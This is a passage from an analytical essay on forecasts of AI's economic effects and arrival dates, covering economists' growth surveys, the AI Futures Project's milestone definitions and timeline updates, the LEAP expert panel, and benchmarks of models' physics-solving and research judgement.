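Published forecasts differ much more than the survey medians do. AI Frontiers' *The Quadrillion-Dollar Disagreement on AI and the Economy* (2026) puts the range of forecasts for extra annual growth at 0.1% to 30%, and the resulting gap at nearly a quadrillion dollars by 2035.

Cunningham argues that "the disagreement is about the AI, not about the economics". He thinks forecasters mostly agree about how quickly firms adopt technology and how well AI can replace people, but expect very different AI. His list of forecasts seems to support this. Acemoglu starts from tasks that a 2023 language model could help with and gets 0.07% a year, while Korinek and Suh start from machines that can do everything and get 18%. They might well have reached each other's answers if they had used each other's assumptions.

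Karger and colleagues reach the opposite conclusion from their survey. If Cunningham were right, economists who assumed the same scenario should have given similar forecasts, and the differences in their overall forecasts should have come from the chances they gave to each scenario. To check, they split the variation in the forecasts into parts. They fitted a probability distribution to each person's forecasts, both overall and under rapid progress, and worked out the distribution that this implied for slow and moderate progress combined. Let *Y* be the outcome, such as growth, let *R* be whether progress is rapid, and let *I* be a forecaster chosen at random. Then

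Var(*Y*) = E[Var(*Y* | *R*, *I*)] + E[Var(E[*Y* | *R*, *I*] | *R*)] + E[Var(E[*Y* | *R*] | *I*)] + Var(E[E[*Y* | *R*] | *I*])

E stands for an average and Var for variance, a measure of spread. The table's rows give results for economists in the same order as the four terms.

| Source of variation | Growth, 2030 | Growth, 2050 | Participation, 2050 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each forecaster's own uncertainty about the outcome in a given scenario | 78.7% | 75.3% | 56.7% |
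| Disagreement between forecasters about the outcome in a given scenario | 16.1% | 19.4% | 39.7% |
| Each forecaster's own uncertainty about which scenario will happen | 4.9% | 5.0% | 3.5% |
| Disagreement between forecasters about which scenario will happen | 0.3% | 0.3% | 0.2% |

Most of the variation comes from individual economists being very unsure of their own forecasts, rather than from disagreement between them. Where they did disagree, it was overwhelmingly about how a given level of AI would affect the economy. Economists who thought rapid progress relatively likely forecast 3.3% growth for 2030 in that scenario, close to the 3.5% forecast by those who thought it unlikely.

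The method could have given a different answer. In an invented example from the paper's appendix, one forecaster gives rapid progress a 40% chance and expects 8% growth with it and 2% without it. Another gives it a 10% chance and expects 6% growth with it and 2.4% without it. The scenarios then account for 89% of the variation.

The real figure is so small because economists expected rapid AI progress to add only about one percentage point to growth by 2030. A quarter of them put the chance of rapid progress at 6.7% or less, and another quarter put it at 20% or more. Moving from 6.7% to 20% would change a forecast of overall growth by little more than a tenth of a percentage point. People who expect 18% or 30% growth were mostly not in the sample, so the result is good evidence about economists but much weaker evidence about the wider debate that Cunningham describes.

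Karger and colleagues also acknowledge that some apparent disagreement about economics could be disagreement about AI. Each scenario combines research, creative work and robots, so two people who assume rapid progress may have different machines in mind. The researchers think this effect is small, because respondents who departed from the scenario descriptions mostly did so in the same way, by assuming better software and worse robots.

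That reply is more convincing for 2030 than for 2050. The scenarios describe AI at the end of 2030 but don't specify how it develops over the next two decades. One economist may have imagined that AI stopped improving in 2031, while another imagined that it became far more capable. Both would have been answering under the "rapid" scenario, so the resulting difference in their forecasts would count as disagreement about economics. Cunningham could therefore still be right about the long run.

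### Why the forecasts are so modest

It is puzzling that economists pictured AI writing prize-winning novels, running companies and compressing years of research into weeks, yet forecast growth below that of the 1960s. They may not have fully taken in the scenario, or they may have taken it in but thought that adoption and bottlenecks matter more than capability.

Bayesian Investor's *FRI's Forecast of AI Impacts* (2026), a post by one of the superforecasters who took part, argues for the first. In a similar survey, the writer gave rapid progress a 49% chance and forecast growth of 32% a year from 2030 to 2050. The post mainly argues that population growth increases output, and that human-level AI amounts to very rapid population growth. The limit on growth would then be something like how fast factories can build robots, and manufacturing can often expand by more than 20% a year. The writer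 suspects that many respondents assumed AI would progress rapidly until 2030 and then stop.

Some of the answers fit this suspicion. In the rapid scenario, AI is at least as good as every freelance programmer, paralegal and bookkeeper and costs no more. Yet economists expected white-collar industries to employ 20–21% of the labour force in both 2030 and 2050, about the same as now. When Karger and colleagues asked which occupations would grow by 2030, the ranking was nearly the same when respondents assumed rapid progress. Karger and colleagues concede that respondents may have relied too heavily on the historical data, which the survey displayed prominently beside each question.

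The economists gave quite different reasons. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, a summary by the Forecasting Research Institute, which ran the survey, groups their written explanations by theme. They pointed out that electricity, cars and personal computers took decades to raise productivity after they became widespread. They expected AI to help unevenly, with human labour as the bottleneck in many sectors. They also noted that power stations, data centres and robot factories take years to build, and that no developed economy has ever sustained growth of 10% or more. They added that an ageing population, trade wars and political unrest could cancel part of the gain.

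The economists' forecasts of AI use are consistent with this. Even with rapid progress, they expected generative AI to assist only 24% of working hours in 2030 and 62% in 2050. In the fixed-proportions example, AI that takes over a quarter of all tasks in 20 years adds about 1.4 percentage points a year to growth. The economists forecast growth of 3.5% in the late 2040s with rapid progress and 2.0% with slow progress, a difference of 1.5 points. Someone could reasonably have given those forecasts if they expected AI to be extremely capable but to take over only about a quarter of the economy's tasks.

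Bayesian Investor replies that AI of this kind would change how adoption works. The adoption of electricity depended on existing factories rebuilding around it. AI that can run a company as well as a good chief executive could start new companies, staff them mostly with copies of itself and take customers from firms that were slow to adapt. If so, the history of electricity is a poor guide to how AI would be adopted. But a new firm would still need permits, power and customers' trust, and in some fields the law would require a person to sign off on the work.

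The timing of the questions also makes the forecasts look more cautious than they are. The growth figure for "2030" covers the period from the start of 2025 to the start of 2030, but AI only has to reach the rapid scenario by the end of 2030. The median economist's 3.3% is therefore mostly a forecast of growth before the AI exists, and it is little evidence of whether respondents understood the scenario.

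Even the forecast for 2045–2049 could be consistent with a boom that had ended by then. One economist quoted by Bayesian Investor made this point, saying that growth would slow once most industries had adopted AI. Most respondents probably did not have this in mind. Under rapid progress, the median economist expected the typical American household's income to rise from about $81,000 in 2023 to about $100,000 in 2050, in 2023 dollars, which is growth of only 0.8% a year. After a decade of explosive growth, that income would surely be much higher, unless nearly all the gains went to people who owned the machines.

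Slow adoption and the dates of the question are enough to explain the modest forecasts for 2030. They explain the 2050 forecasts less convincingly, because firms would by then have had 20 years to adopt AI that could do most jobs at no more than a human's price. Either economists expect human bottlenecks to persist in much of the economy for decades, which is possible, or many of them did not fully work out what the scenario implied. Low participation in the survey makes it hard to say which is more common. Only 30 of the more than 2,000 AI industry professionals on the invitation lists completed it, and those who expected the most dramatic changes may have been the least willing to spend eight hours on a questionnaire. In February 2026, economists in LEAP, a separate expert panel, gave the rapid scenario a median chance of 20%, compared with 10% in this survey, but their growth forecasts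 were only slightly different.

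## How forecasters separate expert-level AI from superintelligence

Forecasters have to define superintelligence to predict when it will arrive, whereas economists can leave it undefined because their questions are about growth and jobs. Forecasters also have a reason to distinguish it from expert-level AI, since the time between the two is the time people would have to prepare.

The most detailed definitions come from the AI Futures Project, a small research group that published the scenario *AI 2027* in April 2025. In the AXRP podcast interview *Eli Lifland on AI 2027*, Lifland, one of its writers, says the scenario goes from automated coding to superintelligence in about a year. Superintelligence there means AI much better than the best humans at every cognitive task. The group's *AI Futures Model* (2025) mostly drops the term "AGI" and uses five milestones, each defined precisely in a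 footnote.

| Milestone | What the AI can do | The more precise test |
|---|---|---|
| Automated Coder (AC) | Replace an AI company's entire coding staff | Working alone, it gets as much done as the company's human coders would without AI, using 5% of the company's computing power |
| Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) | Replace all the company's human researchers | It is an AC, and its research taste is as good as if every researcher were as skilled as the best one, using 1% of the computing power |
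| Superintelligent AI Researcher (SIAR) | Far outdo the best researcher | Its lead over the company's best researcher is twice that researcher's lead over the median one |
| Top-human-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI) | At least match top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks | With a large technology company's resources and three months to prepare, it can fully automate 95% of remote jobs in the US |
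| Artificial superintelligence (ASI) | Far outdo the best humans at virtually all cognitive tasks | In 95% of those jobs, its lead over the best human is twice the best human's lead over the median professional |

*Research taste* means skill at choosing research directions, picking experiments and learning from them. Automated coding lets a company run its experiments sooner, but the company still needs research taste to know which ones are worth running.

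The expert-level system could qualify as an Automated Coder, because that test measures total output. Enough copies of a competent programmer might do the work of the whole staff, if they fit within 5% of the computing power. The system isn't a SAR, because a SAR's research taste must match that of the company's best researcher.

*Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) describes TED-AI both as AI that can automate all white-collar work and as AI better than top human experts at virtually all tasks. An expert-level system that matched ordinary professionals but not top experts would fail the second description. It might still meet the first, because most jobs belong to ordinary professionals, and an employer could replace them with a system that is only as good as they are, even if thousands of lawyers were still better at law.

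The group has also changed how it treats speed and copying. The main milestone in *AI 2027* was a "superhuman coder", as productive as a company whose coders were all as good as its best one, each sped up 30 times and copied 30 times, which gives 900 times as many coder-hours. The newer milestones set a computing budget instead, and an ASI's work must be *qualitatively* better, so a million fast copies of the expert-level system would not count as an ASI.

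### Twice the lead of the best human

To count as ASI, a system must lead the best human by twice as much as the best human leads the median professional. If the median professional scores 100 on some measure of ability and the best human scores 160, a TED-AI has to score at least 160. The best human's lead is 60 points, so an ASI needs a lead of 120 points over the best human, or a score of 280.

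The result depends on what the scores measure. Suppose the median lawyer takes 16 hours to review a contract and the best takes 10, with quality held equal. In a working year of 1,600 hours, the median lawyer reviews 100 contracts and the best reviews 160, so an ASI, which must beat the best by twice that gap, has to review 280. If testers record hours per contract instead, the best lawyer leads by 6 hours, and an ASI has to be 12 hours faster still. It would have to review each contract in minus 2 hours, which is impossible.

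| How testers compare the lawyers | Lead of the best lawyer | What an ASI must do |
|---|---|---|
| Contracts per year | 60 contracts | 280 contracts a year |
| Ratio of contracts per year | 1.6 times as many | About 410 contracts a year |
| Hours per contract | 6 hours | −2 hours per contract |

The three rows describe the same two lawyers. "Twice as far above" has no definite meaning until someone chooses a scale, and most kinds of professional skill have no obvious scale.

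The AI Futures Project has a solution to this, which is to convert every score into a rank. One imagines drawing an unlimited number of people from the same process that produced the real ones, for instance by sampling from parallel Earths. The AI's percentile *p* is the share of these people it beats. The number of standard deviations *s* is then the point on a bell curve that has a share *p* of the curve below it. The median person is at *s* = 0, so the requirement becomes

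*s*_ASI = *s*_best + 2 × (*s*_best − 0) = 3 × *s*_best

Ranks are the same whether testers measure contracts or hours, so the negative times disappear. In a profession with a million members, the best is about one in a million, or 4.75 standard deviations above the median, and an ASI must be 14.3 above it. That means 280 contracts per year if contracts per year follow a bell curve, or about 410 if their logarithms do. The answer now depends on how human ability is distributed, which is an empirical question.

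On this scale, an expert-level system that matches the 90th percentile scores 1.28. That is about a quarter of the way from the median professional to the best, and about a tenth of the way from the median to ASI.

Superintelligence would also be easier to reach in small professions. In a field with only 1,000 members, the best professional would be at about 3.1 and an ASI at 9.3. To avoid this, the project defines the median professional as the median of everyone who took the SAT (the US college admissions test), if they had all trained for the job.

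A harder problem is that the scale extends far beyond any data. On a bell curve, a person 14.3 standard deviations above the median would be about 1 in 5 × 10⁴⁵, and only around 10¹¹ people have ever lived. The method also fails if human ability has a ceiling, because an AI slightly above that ceiling would count as an ASI despite its tiny lead. It would beat everyone on every parallel Earth, which would put it at the 100th percentile, or infinitely many standard deviations above the median.

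The definition still has some use, although nobody could use it to settle a close case. Like Chalmers's comparison with a mouse, it takes a known distance and adds it above the best human, but a distance between two people is much easier to study than one between a person and a mouse.

### From automated coding to superintelligence

The AI Futures Project forecasts the milestones with a model that mostly concerns AI research. The December 2025 version derived the date of the Automated Coder from METR's measurements of *time horizons*. An AI's time horizon is the length of software task it can complete at a given success rate, measured by how long the task takes a person. The dates of the later milestones depend on how quickly AI improves at research taste and how much that speeds up research. The group calls its translation from research ability to general ability "very rough", so the dates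 for TED-AI and ASI are less certain than those for the coder.

The time from full automation of research to ASI depends heavily on whether each doubling of research speed takes less time than the one before. Suppose the first doubling takes six months. If each later doubling takes 0.7 times as long as the one before, ten doublings take about 19 months, and the total stays under 20 months however many more follow. If each takes 1.2 times as long, ten doublings take about 13 years.

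*AI 2027* assumed a ratio of about 0.7. With Lifland's median estimates, the December model gives 1.2 when only research taste improves. The uncertainty is wide, since doublings kept getting faster in 38% of simulations, and 17% were at least as extreme as *AI 2027*. Growth in computing power also shortens the time from expert-level AI to superintelligence in every case.

After adjusting for what the model leaves out, Lifland gave a 30% chance that ASI would arrive within one year of the Automated Coder and a 60% chance within three. The model's own figures were 26% and 43%. Lifland raised them mainly because AI might also speed up the design and manufacture of chips, and because companies with vast amounts of AI labour could switch to research that needs fewer large experiments.

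These odds cover the whole period from coding to ASI. The period from TED-AI to ASI must be shorter, but it could still last years if progress stalled until companies built more data centres.

In the model, milestones that arrive early also tend to be close together. Among the simulations in which a superhuman coder arrives in 2027, 35% have doublings that speed up more than in *AI 2027*, about twice the overall share. Daniel Kokotajlo, *AI 2027*'s lead author, isn't sure this pattern is right, because if the milestones come late, companies will by then have accumulated enormous computing power, and the final steps could be extremely fast.

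In August 2026, however, the AI Futures Project began accounting for the time it takes to train a new model before a company can benefit from a better algorithm. This lowers the forecast probability of very fast progress to ASI.

### Dates for expert-dominating AI

*Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (AI Futures Project, 2026) collects Kokotajlo and Lifland's published forecasts, which show how much a careful person's median can move. The table gives their medians for AGI. They now use that term to mean TED-AI, but their earliest forecasts used looser definitions.

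| Date of forecast | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 2029 | 2060 |
| April 2025 | 2028 | 2031 |
| January 2026 | December 2030 | January 2035 |
| April 2026 | About mid-2029 | About mid-2033 |

The last row is approximate because the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reports only that both medians moved earlier by about a year and a half. Coding agents had improved faster than either forecaster expected.

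Newspapers have sometimes made these changes look larger than they were. The Guardian and The Independent, among others, compared the most likely year in the old forecast with a median from the new model. When a forecast includes some chance of very long delays, its median is later than its most likely year, so this comparison exaggerated the shift. Several articles also attributed Lifland's later dates to Kokotajlo, and some implied that the group had been confident of a 2027 arrival. Kokotajlo's own median moved by about two and a half years between April 2025 and January 2026.

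In November 2026 the forecasts moved sharply earlier. Lifland and colleagues now all expect a SAR to arrive in 2027, and they put the chance of TED-AI arriving before 2028 at between 35% and 65%, depending on the forecaster. Both forecasts assume that nobody deliberately slows development much.

The main cause was a report by METR, which estimated that research at Anthropic was progressing about twice as fast as its historical rate and guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. Lifland and colleagues take this to mean that AI alone was speeding up progress 1.7 times, presumably because 2 to the power 0.8 is about 1.7. In August, even Kokotajlo's settings, the most aggressive in the group, had given less than a 4% chance of a speed-up that large by November. But METR would not have been surprised by an overall rate anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times the historical one, which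 by the same calculation puts the speed-up from AI alone between 1.2 and 2.4 times.

They checked the date of a SAR in several ways.

| Method | Date of a SAR |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent trend in research taste in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| Extend workers' own reports of how much AI speeds up their work | Mid-2028 |
| Extend Anthropic's figures on how far it has automated its research tasks | Late 2027 |
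| Extend the growth in research speed-up per point on a capability index | July or December 2027 |
| Keep only the model's simulations that match a 1.7-fold speed-up in November | February 2027 |

The agreement counts for less because several of these methods depend on evidence from a single company, some of it from its own staff. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz (2026) agrees with the direction of the change but puts the chance of a SAR in 2027 a little under 50%. He also thinks forecasters should have made a large part of the change months earlier, when Anthropic and OpenAI were already describing their internal pace.

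Dates for ASI are harder to estimate. Lifland and colleagues mention a toy model by Tom Davidson in which superintelligence arrives in around a year if AI research can keep accelerating through better software alone. In the December model, with Lifland's median estimates, research taste alone did not produce that acceleration. Mowshowitz reports that Dwarkesh Patel now expects superintelligence by 2030. Lifland's December odds suggest a similar date. If an Automated Coder arrived during 2027, they imply about a 60% chance of ASI by the same point in 2030, and the recent speed-up is a reason to raise that estimate somewhat.

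Mowshowitz uses "superintelligence" more broadly than the AI Futures Project does. He applies it to an AI that can fully automate AI research or do all digital tasks, so a SAR or a TED-AI qualifies. He describes the usual meaning as AI able to do "approximately all of the things better than you". An expert-level system comes close to meeting that description if "you" is an ordinary reader, because it is better than any one person at nearly every profession except their own. A forecaster who predicts "superintelligence in 2027" and one who predicts "TED-AI in 2027" may therefore mean the same kind of system.

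### How firm the dates are

METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) criticises the December model for relying heavily on time horizons. One parameter controls whether each doubling of the time horizon is easier to achieve than the last. Changing it can move the forecast for the Automated Coder from 2028 to 2049, and METR suspects that time horizons are too poorly defined to settle its value. METR's alternative doesn't treat coding and research taste as separate skills, so it doesn't forecast how long it would take to get from a SAR to ASI.

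The AI Futures Project partly accepted this criticism. In August it added two other ways to estimate when the Automated Coder will arrive, one using AI companies' revenue and one using *coding uplift*, the factor by which AI speeds up programmers. The simplest version of the uplift method assumes that uplift minus one grows exponentially. Kokotajlo estimated that uplift was 2, that uplift minus one doubled every five months, and that an Automated Coder corresponded to an uplift of 20. Uplift minus one then has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes log₂ 19, or about 4.2, doublings. At five months each, these take 21 months, so the coder would arrive around May 2028.

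This calculation is much less sensitive to its assumptions. Increasing the doubling time from five months to ten would delay the coder by less than two years, while the disputed parameter could add 21 years. All three methods gave similar dates in August. But the uplift figures come largely from surveys and personal estimates, and a separate METR study had found a much smaller effect, between 1.04 and 1.2.

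### What a panel of experts forecast

A much larger group of forecasters expects expert-level AI decades later. The Forecasting Research Institute runs the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which regularly surveys AI scientists, people in industry, policy researchers, economists and superforecasters. Its *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports the panel's eighth survey wave, from April and May 2026.

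The panel forecast the arrival of AGI, defined as a commercially available system that can outperform a 90th-percentile professional, by 2025 standards, on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks in *every* primarily non-physical occupation. The system must also cost no more than five times as much to run as the equivalent human labour.

This threshold is just above what the expert-level system reaches. A system that only equals the 90th percentile doesn't outperform it, and one that matches the median professional falls well short. The word "every" also makes the definition strict about breadth.

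Respondents estimated the chance that, before 2100, more than half the panel would agree that such a system existed. They then estimated the year this would happen, assuming it did. The median expert gave an 80% chance and the year 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. Superforecasters also gave an 80% chance, and their estimate for the year was 2047.

The group's median forecasts were an 80% chance of AGI this century and a 50% chance that it comes by 2050 if it comes at all. Together, these imply a 40% chance of AGI by 2050, so "experts expect AGI by 2050" slightly overstates the result. The overall chance reaches 50% around 2057, when the conditional chance reaches 62.5%. These calculations are approximate because they treat the group's medians as if one person had given them.

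A footnote to the same article sets a higher bar: the system must outperform "the top human performance" on the vast majority of non-physical work tasks. In the earlier example of a country with a million lawyers, almost 100,000 could be better than a system that met the main text's definition, while none would be better than one that met the footnote's. The main text is far more specific, so it probably reflects what respondents saw. If some of them had the higher bar in mind, their dates would be later for that reason alone.

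Surprisingly, the AI Futures Project forecasts an earlier date than the LEAP panel does, even though its milestone is harder to reach. TED-AI has to match the top experts, while LEAP's AGI only has to beat the 90th percentile. Lifland and colleagues give TED-AI roughly even odds of arriving before 2028, and the panel's median for AGI is more than twenty years later. The different definitions can't explain this gap, and if anything they make the disagreement look smaller than it is.

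LEAP's other conditions explain some of the gap. LEAP counts AGI only if it is on sale, affordable and recognised by a majority of the panel. Its respondents could also allow for regulation, which the AI Futures Project assumes away, and they answered six months before METR's report on Anthropic. These differences could easily add several years to the panel's forecast, but they seem unlikely to add twenty unless the experts expected a very long pause.

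AI progress has so far been faster than the panel expected. In the same wave, the median expert forecast that the longest time horizon at 80% success would be 3.4 hours at the end of 2026, up from 1.5 hours when the survey opened. Before the survey closed, METR measured 3.1 hours for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model.

Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared several groups' forecasts with 18 months of progress. Superforecasters and the public underestimated it most, and AI experts somewhat less. AI company leaders were a little too optimistic, since what they expected within six months tended to take six to 18 months. These results are a reason to expect AGI, as LEAP defines it, well before 2050, though 18 months of progress is weak evidence about a forecast spanning decades.

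### A share of the panel or a probability

The panel's first results, from 2025, are easy to mistake for forecasts about superintelligence. In the abstract of *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) write that the vast majority of LEAP forecasts "fall far short" of AI leaders' warnings about imminent superintelligence. Read alone, that sentence could suggest that the experts predicted a late arrival for superintelligence, but they were not asked for a date.

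The forecasts were about more specific things, such as whether AI would solve or substantially help to solve a Millennium Prize problem in mathematics by 2040. The median expert gave this a 60% chance, and AI did it in September 2026. An expert who thought it might take until 2040 was probably sceptical about imminent superintelligence too, so the sentence in the abstract is a fair inference, although it compares answers to one set of questions with warnings about something else.

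The question closest to superintelligence was about the slow, moderate and rapid scenarios for 2030, an early use of the approach in the economists' survey. Respondents predicted what *percentage of LEAP panellists* would choose each scenario as the best match at the end of 2030, but the institute first reported the answers as the probability of each scenario.

A commenter on *Introducing LEAP*, the post that launched the panel, explained that a forecast of how many panellists will choose the slow scenario doesn't reveal how likely the forecaster thinks slow progress is. Someone who expects 30% of panellists to choose it should answer 30%, whether they are 51% or 99% sure of that prediction.

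The effect can be large. Let *p* be a respondent's probability of rapid progress, *a* the share of the panel that would choose "rapid" if it happened, and *b* the share that would choose it anyway if it didn't. The respondent's expected share is

*p* × *a* + (1 − *p*) × *b*

A respondent with *p* = 20%, *a* = 80% and *b* = 5% would answer 20%. A respondent with *p* = 5%, *a* = 80% and *b* = 17% would also answer about 20%, despite thinking rapid progress is only a quarter as likely.

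titotal, in *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*, argued that many respondents had probably misread the question as well, because it was long and complicated and gave no reminder of what it was asking for. If so, some answers were probabilities and others were shares, and nobody can now separate them. titotal suggested asking directly for the probability of each scenario, with separate questions about how the panel would vote.

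The institute corrected its wording to say that the average expert expected 23% of panellists to choose the rapid scenario, rather than that the scenario had a 23% chance of happening. It maintained that the error did not affect its main findings, and defended the format because it needs questions it can eventually score. People may never agree on whether progress was "rapid", but a panel's vote in 2030 will be on record. That is a good reason to use a panel, but the institute could have asked for the probability that a majority would choose "rapid". The economists' survey, which began that autumn, asked for the probability that a panel would choose each scenario.

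### Every task and every occupation

Small changes in wording can move a forecast by much more than the predicted gap between AGI and superintelligence. In a 2023 survey of academic AI researchers, which the AI Futures Project cites, the median date was 2047 for machines that could do every possible task better than people without help, but 2116 for every occupation to become "fully automatable".

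The dates differ by 69 years and seem to be in the wrong order. An occupation consists of tasks, so machines that outperformed people at every possible task could do every occupation. The milestone for occupations should therefore come no later than the one for tasks.

A comment on *The case for AGI by 2030* suggests that the researchers may not have thought about the question very carefully. Or they may have been thinking of jobs for which customers would insist on a human, such as priest or nanny. People might keep those jobs for that reason, but a job is "automatable" as long as a machine *could* do it. The answers also changed a great deal depending on whether the survey asked for the probability of a milestone by a given year or the year in which it would reach a given probability, even though both describe the same curve.

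Even the earlier date, 2047, could be called a forecast of either AGI or ASI. The AI Futures Project treats it as a forecast of AGI, but a machine that outperformed all humans at every possible task would reach the top level of the DeepMind scale, which is ASI.

Questions on forecasting sites such as Metaculus, where anyone can post a prediction, also differ in the kind of AI they describe. In 2018 Kokotajlo used a Metaculus question on parity between human and machine intelligence, and in 2020 Lifland answered another, on "weakly general AI", with a median of 2041. Lifland thinks the date for AGI proper would probably have been later, and notes that even parity might come before TED-AI. At the end of 2025, a combined estimate from Metaculus and the prediction market Manifold gave a 50% chance of AGI by 2030. If the questions behind that figure differed as much as those two, it combines forecasts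 for different kinds of AI. A single date for AGI also doesn't indicate how long superintelligence would take to follow. Müller and Bostrom asked about that interval directly in their survey.

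## Uneven abilities and the case for dropping the term

There may never be a gap between expert-level AI and superintelligence. Actual systems' abilities are much more uneven than in forecasts of the gap's length, which are based on AI reaching expert level in nearly every field at about the same time and then improving further. By the time a system reaches a professional standard in its weakest field, it may have long since passed that standard in its other fields. The test case used so far is a system exactly as good as a professional at everything. Engineers would probably have to build such a system on purpose, by holding it back wherever it was ahead.

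### When the weakest field catches up

How far ahead the other fields would be depends on how uneven the system is. Suppose we measure the system's ability in each of 100 fields in standard deviations above that field's median professional, and that these abilities follow a bell curve and rise together. The lowest of 100 draws from a bell curve is, on average, about 2.5 standard deviations below the middle. If the abilities have a standard deviation of 2 across fields, the typical field is at about 5 when the weakest reaches the median professional. That is slightly above the best of a million professionals, who, as before, is at about 4.75.

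| Spread between fields | Level of the typical field when the weakest matches the median professional | Share of fields in which the system then beats the best of a million | The same share if the weakest field has to match the 90th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | None | None |
| 1 | 2.5 | 1% | 17% |
| 2 | 5.0 | 55% | 78% |
| 4 | 10.0 | 91% | 95% |

When it first qualified as expert-level, the system in the bottom row would outperform everybody in more than nine fields out of ten. It would have a good claim to the top level of the 2023 DeepMind scale, which requires no minimum margin. It still wouldn't meet the AI Futures Project's definition of ASI, which works out to being about 14.3 standard deviations ahead in 95% of remote jobs. The system would be that far ahead in only about 14% of fields.

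The spreads are invented, and nobody has measured the real one. The result also depends on how strict the definition is. If it ignores the five weakest fields, the 55% in the third row falls to about 23%. But some definitions ignore very little. The LEAP panel's AGI has to pass in *every* non-physical occupation, so the system the panel expects in 2050 may have surpassed people in most occupations years earlier.

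Weak fields can also catch up quickly, because developers work on them. R&D World reports that when the ARC Prize Foundation launched ARC-AGI-3, a set of games whose rules the player has to work out, every leading model scored below 1%. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Astra scored 62.7% in the standard set-up and 99.9% with an OpenAI adapter that preserves the model's hidden reasoning between moves. If most weak fields improve like that, the spread in abilities will shrink before the last field reaches expert level.

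### Proofs and physics problems

The AI systems of late 2026 are strongest in mathematics and related fields. On 23 November, Anthropic and then OpenAI released AI-written proofs that VP ≠ VNP, a problem open since the late 1970s, as the computer scientist Scott Aaronson reported in "I've been drinking wine in my kitchen". The problem concerns two numbers calculated from a square table of numbers. For a table with rows *a*, *b* and *c*, *d*, the determinant is *ad* − *bc* and the permanent is *ad* + *bc*. A computer can find the determinant of an *n* × *n* table in roughly *n*³ steps, using a shortcut that depends on the minus signs. The proofs show that the permanent has no comparable shortcut, since the number of additions and multiplications it needs grows faster than any fixed power of *n*.

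Earlier that month, a startup called Physical Superintelligence proved the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture, which limits how much quantum computers can gain on problems without special structure. A quantum computer can't answer yes-or-no questions on most random inputs with exponentially fewer reads of the data than an ordinary computer needs. The company's system found the proof on the third day of a run, according to "AI-Assisted Proof Settles Longstanding Question About Quantum Speedups" (The Quantum Insider, November 2026). Aaronson adds that human experts have gone through this proof and understood it.

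That system used an Anthropic model that isn't available to the public, so the proof can't show how uneven any released model is. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) tested publicly available models. It used 50 unpublished problems from specialists in eleven areas of theoretical physics, from fluid flow to quantum gravity. Each problem has a definite answer that is hard to guess, and a world expert could typically solve it in a day or less. One of the researchers took about a day to adapt an old calculation about black holes from five dimensions to four. The agents got no hints and usually had eight hours.

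| Agent's model | Solved with web search, out of 50 | Solved without web search | Cost per problem with web search, at list prices |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 49 | 46 | $2.33 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 46 | 46 | $4.81 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 34 | 31 | $1.90 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 27 | 25 | $0.75 |
| GLM 5.3 | 21 | 26 | $6.23 |

Removing web access made little difference, apparently because the models had memorised much of the literature. Astra failed only one problem, which asked for an equation that would produce a given curve, and every other model failed it too. Astra had at first seemed to fail several more, but the contributors checked and found that its answers were right and their own solutions contained mistakes.

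Chandra and colleagues think that some models may already calculate better than the best human researchers, even in specialised topics. The evidence that these models are better is weaker than the evidence that they are as good, because no human sat the test, each agent took it only once, and some contributors had used AI to help solve the problems they submitted. Chandra and colleagues call the problems "turn-the-crank" research, meaning that they extend known results with known techniques. In their experience, agents are poor at choosing interesting problems and at switching to an easier related problem when the first is too hard. They acknowledge that they haven't measured this and that other physicists may have found otherwise.

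### Judging proposals

Anthropic researchers Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) tried to measure part of that skill in *TASTE*, which tested whether models can tell good proposals for AI safety research from poor ones. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 135 proposals in answer to 45 questions. Ten researchers with six months to four years of experience scored them from 1 to 5, discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. Baig and colleagues then kept 92 pairs of proposals in which one researcher was strongly confident and had scored the proposals at least two points apart. The model had to pick the proposal in each pair that the researcher preferred.

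Other researchers' scores agreed with those choices an estimated 77% of the time. The models scored between about 41% and 60%, while guessing would score 50%. Anthropic's Fable 5 scored highest, improving from 48% to 60% when allowed to think for longer. With so few pairs, each score is uncertain by about ten percentage points either way, so even 60% is only just distinguishable from guessing. Sarah Wang (November 2026), in "GPT-6.2 Astra scores below chance on TASTE", reran the test with newer models and found no improvement.

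Fable 5's errors followed a pattern, though. It agreed with the researchers on 69% of the 74 pairs that answered different questions. To average 60% overall, it must have agreed on only about a quarter of the 18 pairs that answered the same question, which is much worse than guessing. This is probably because models give a proposal too much credit for answering the question closely, despite instructions not to, as Baig and colleagues found. Such a consistent mistake may be fairly easy to train away.

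The human score is also less impressive than it looks because, as a commenter on the LessWrong version of *TASTE* pointed out, the researchers discussed their scores with each other before settling them, while the models didn't. Before talking, the researchers agreed with outside colleagues only 53% of the time, although that figure includes many close calls that the final test leaves out. One of the paper's authors conceded that it would be fairer to say models do worse than *pairs* of researchers after a discussion. So the test doesn't show that models are worse than a single professional, which is the comparison that matters for expert level.

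Two other studies find weak judgement. *IdeaTaste* (2026) had six models write more than 90,000 research proposals from the literature up to 2025, and compared them with what researchers published in 2026. In a blind review, experts rated the AI proposals closest to the human papers on presentation and furthest behind on expected success. Proposals whose ideas no human paper shared did worst, which is evidence against models seeing opportunities that people have missed. *rTaste* (2026) had agents read a new paper, suggest five cheap experiments and choose the best. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol made most of the non-obvious suggestions that went beyond the paper, but there was no evidence that agents chose better than they would have by taking the first experiment on their own list.

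### Guessing, and ordinary office work

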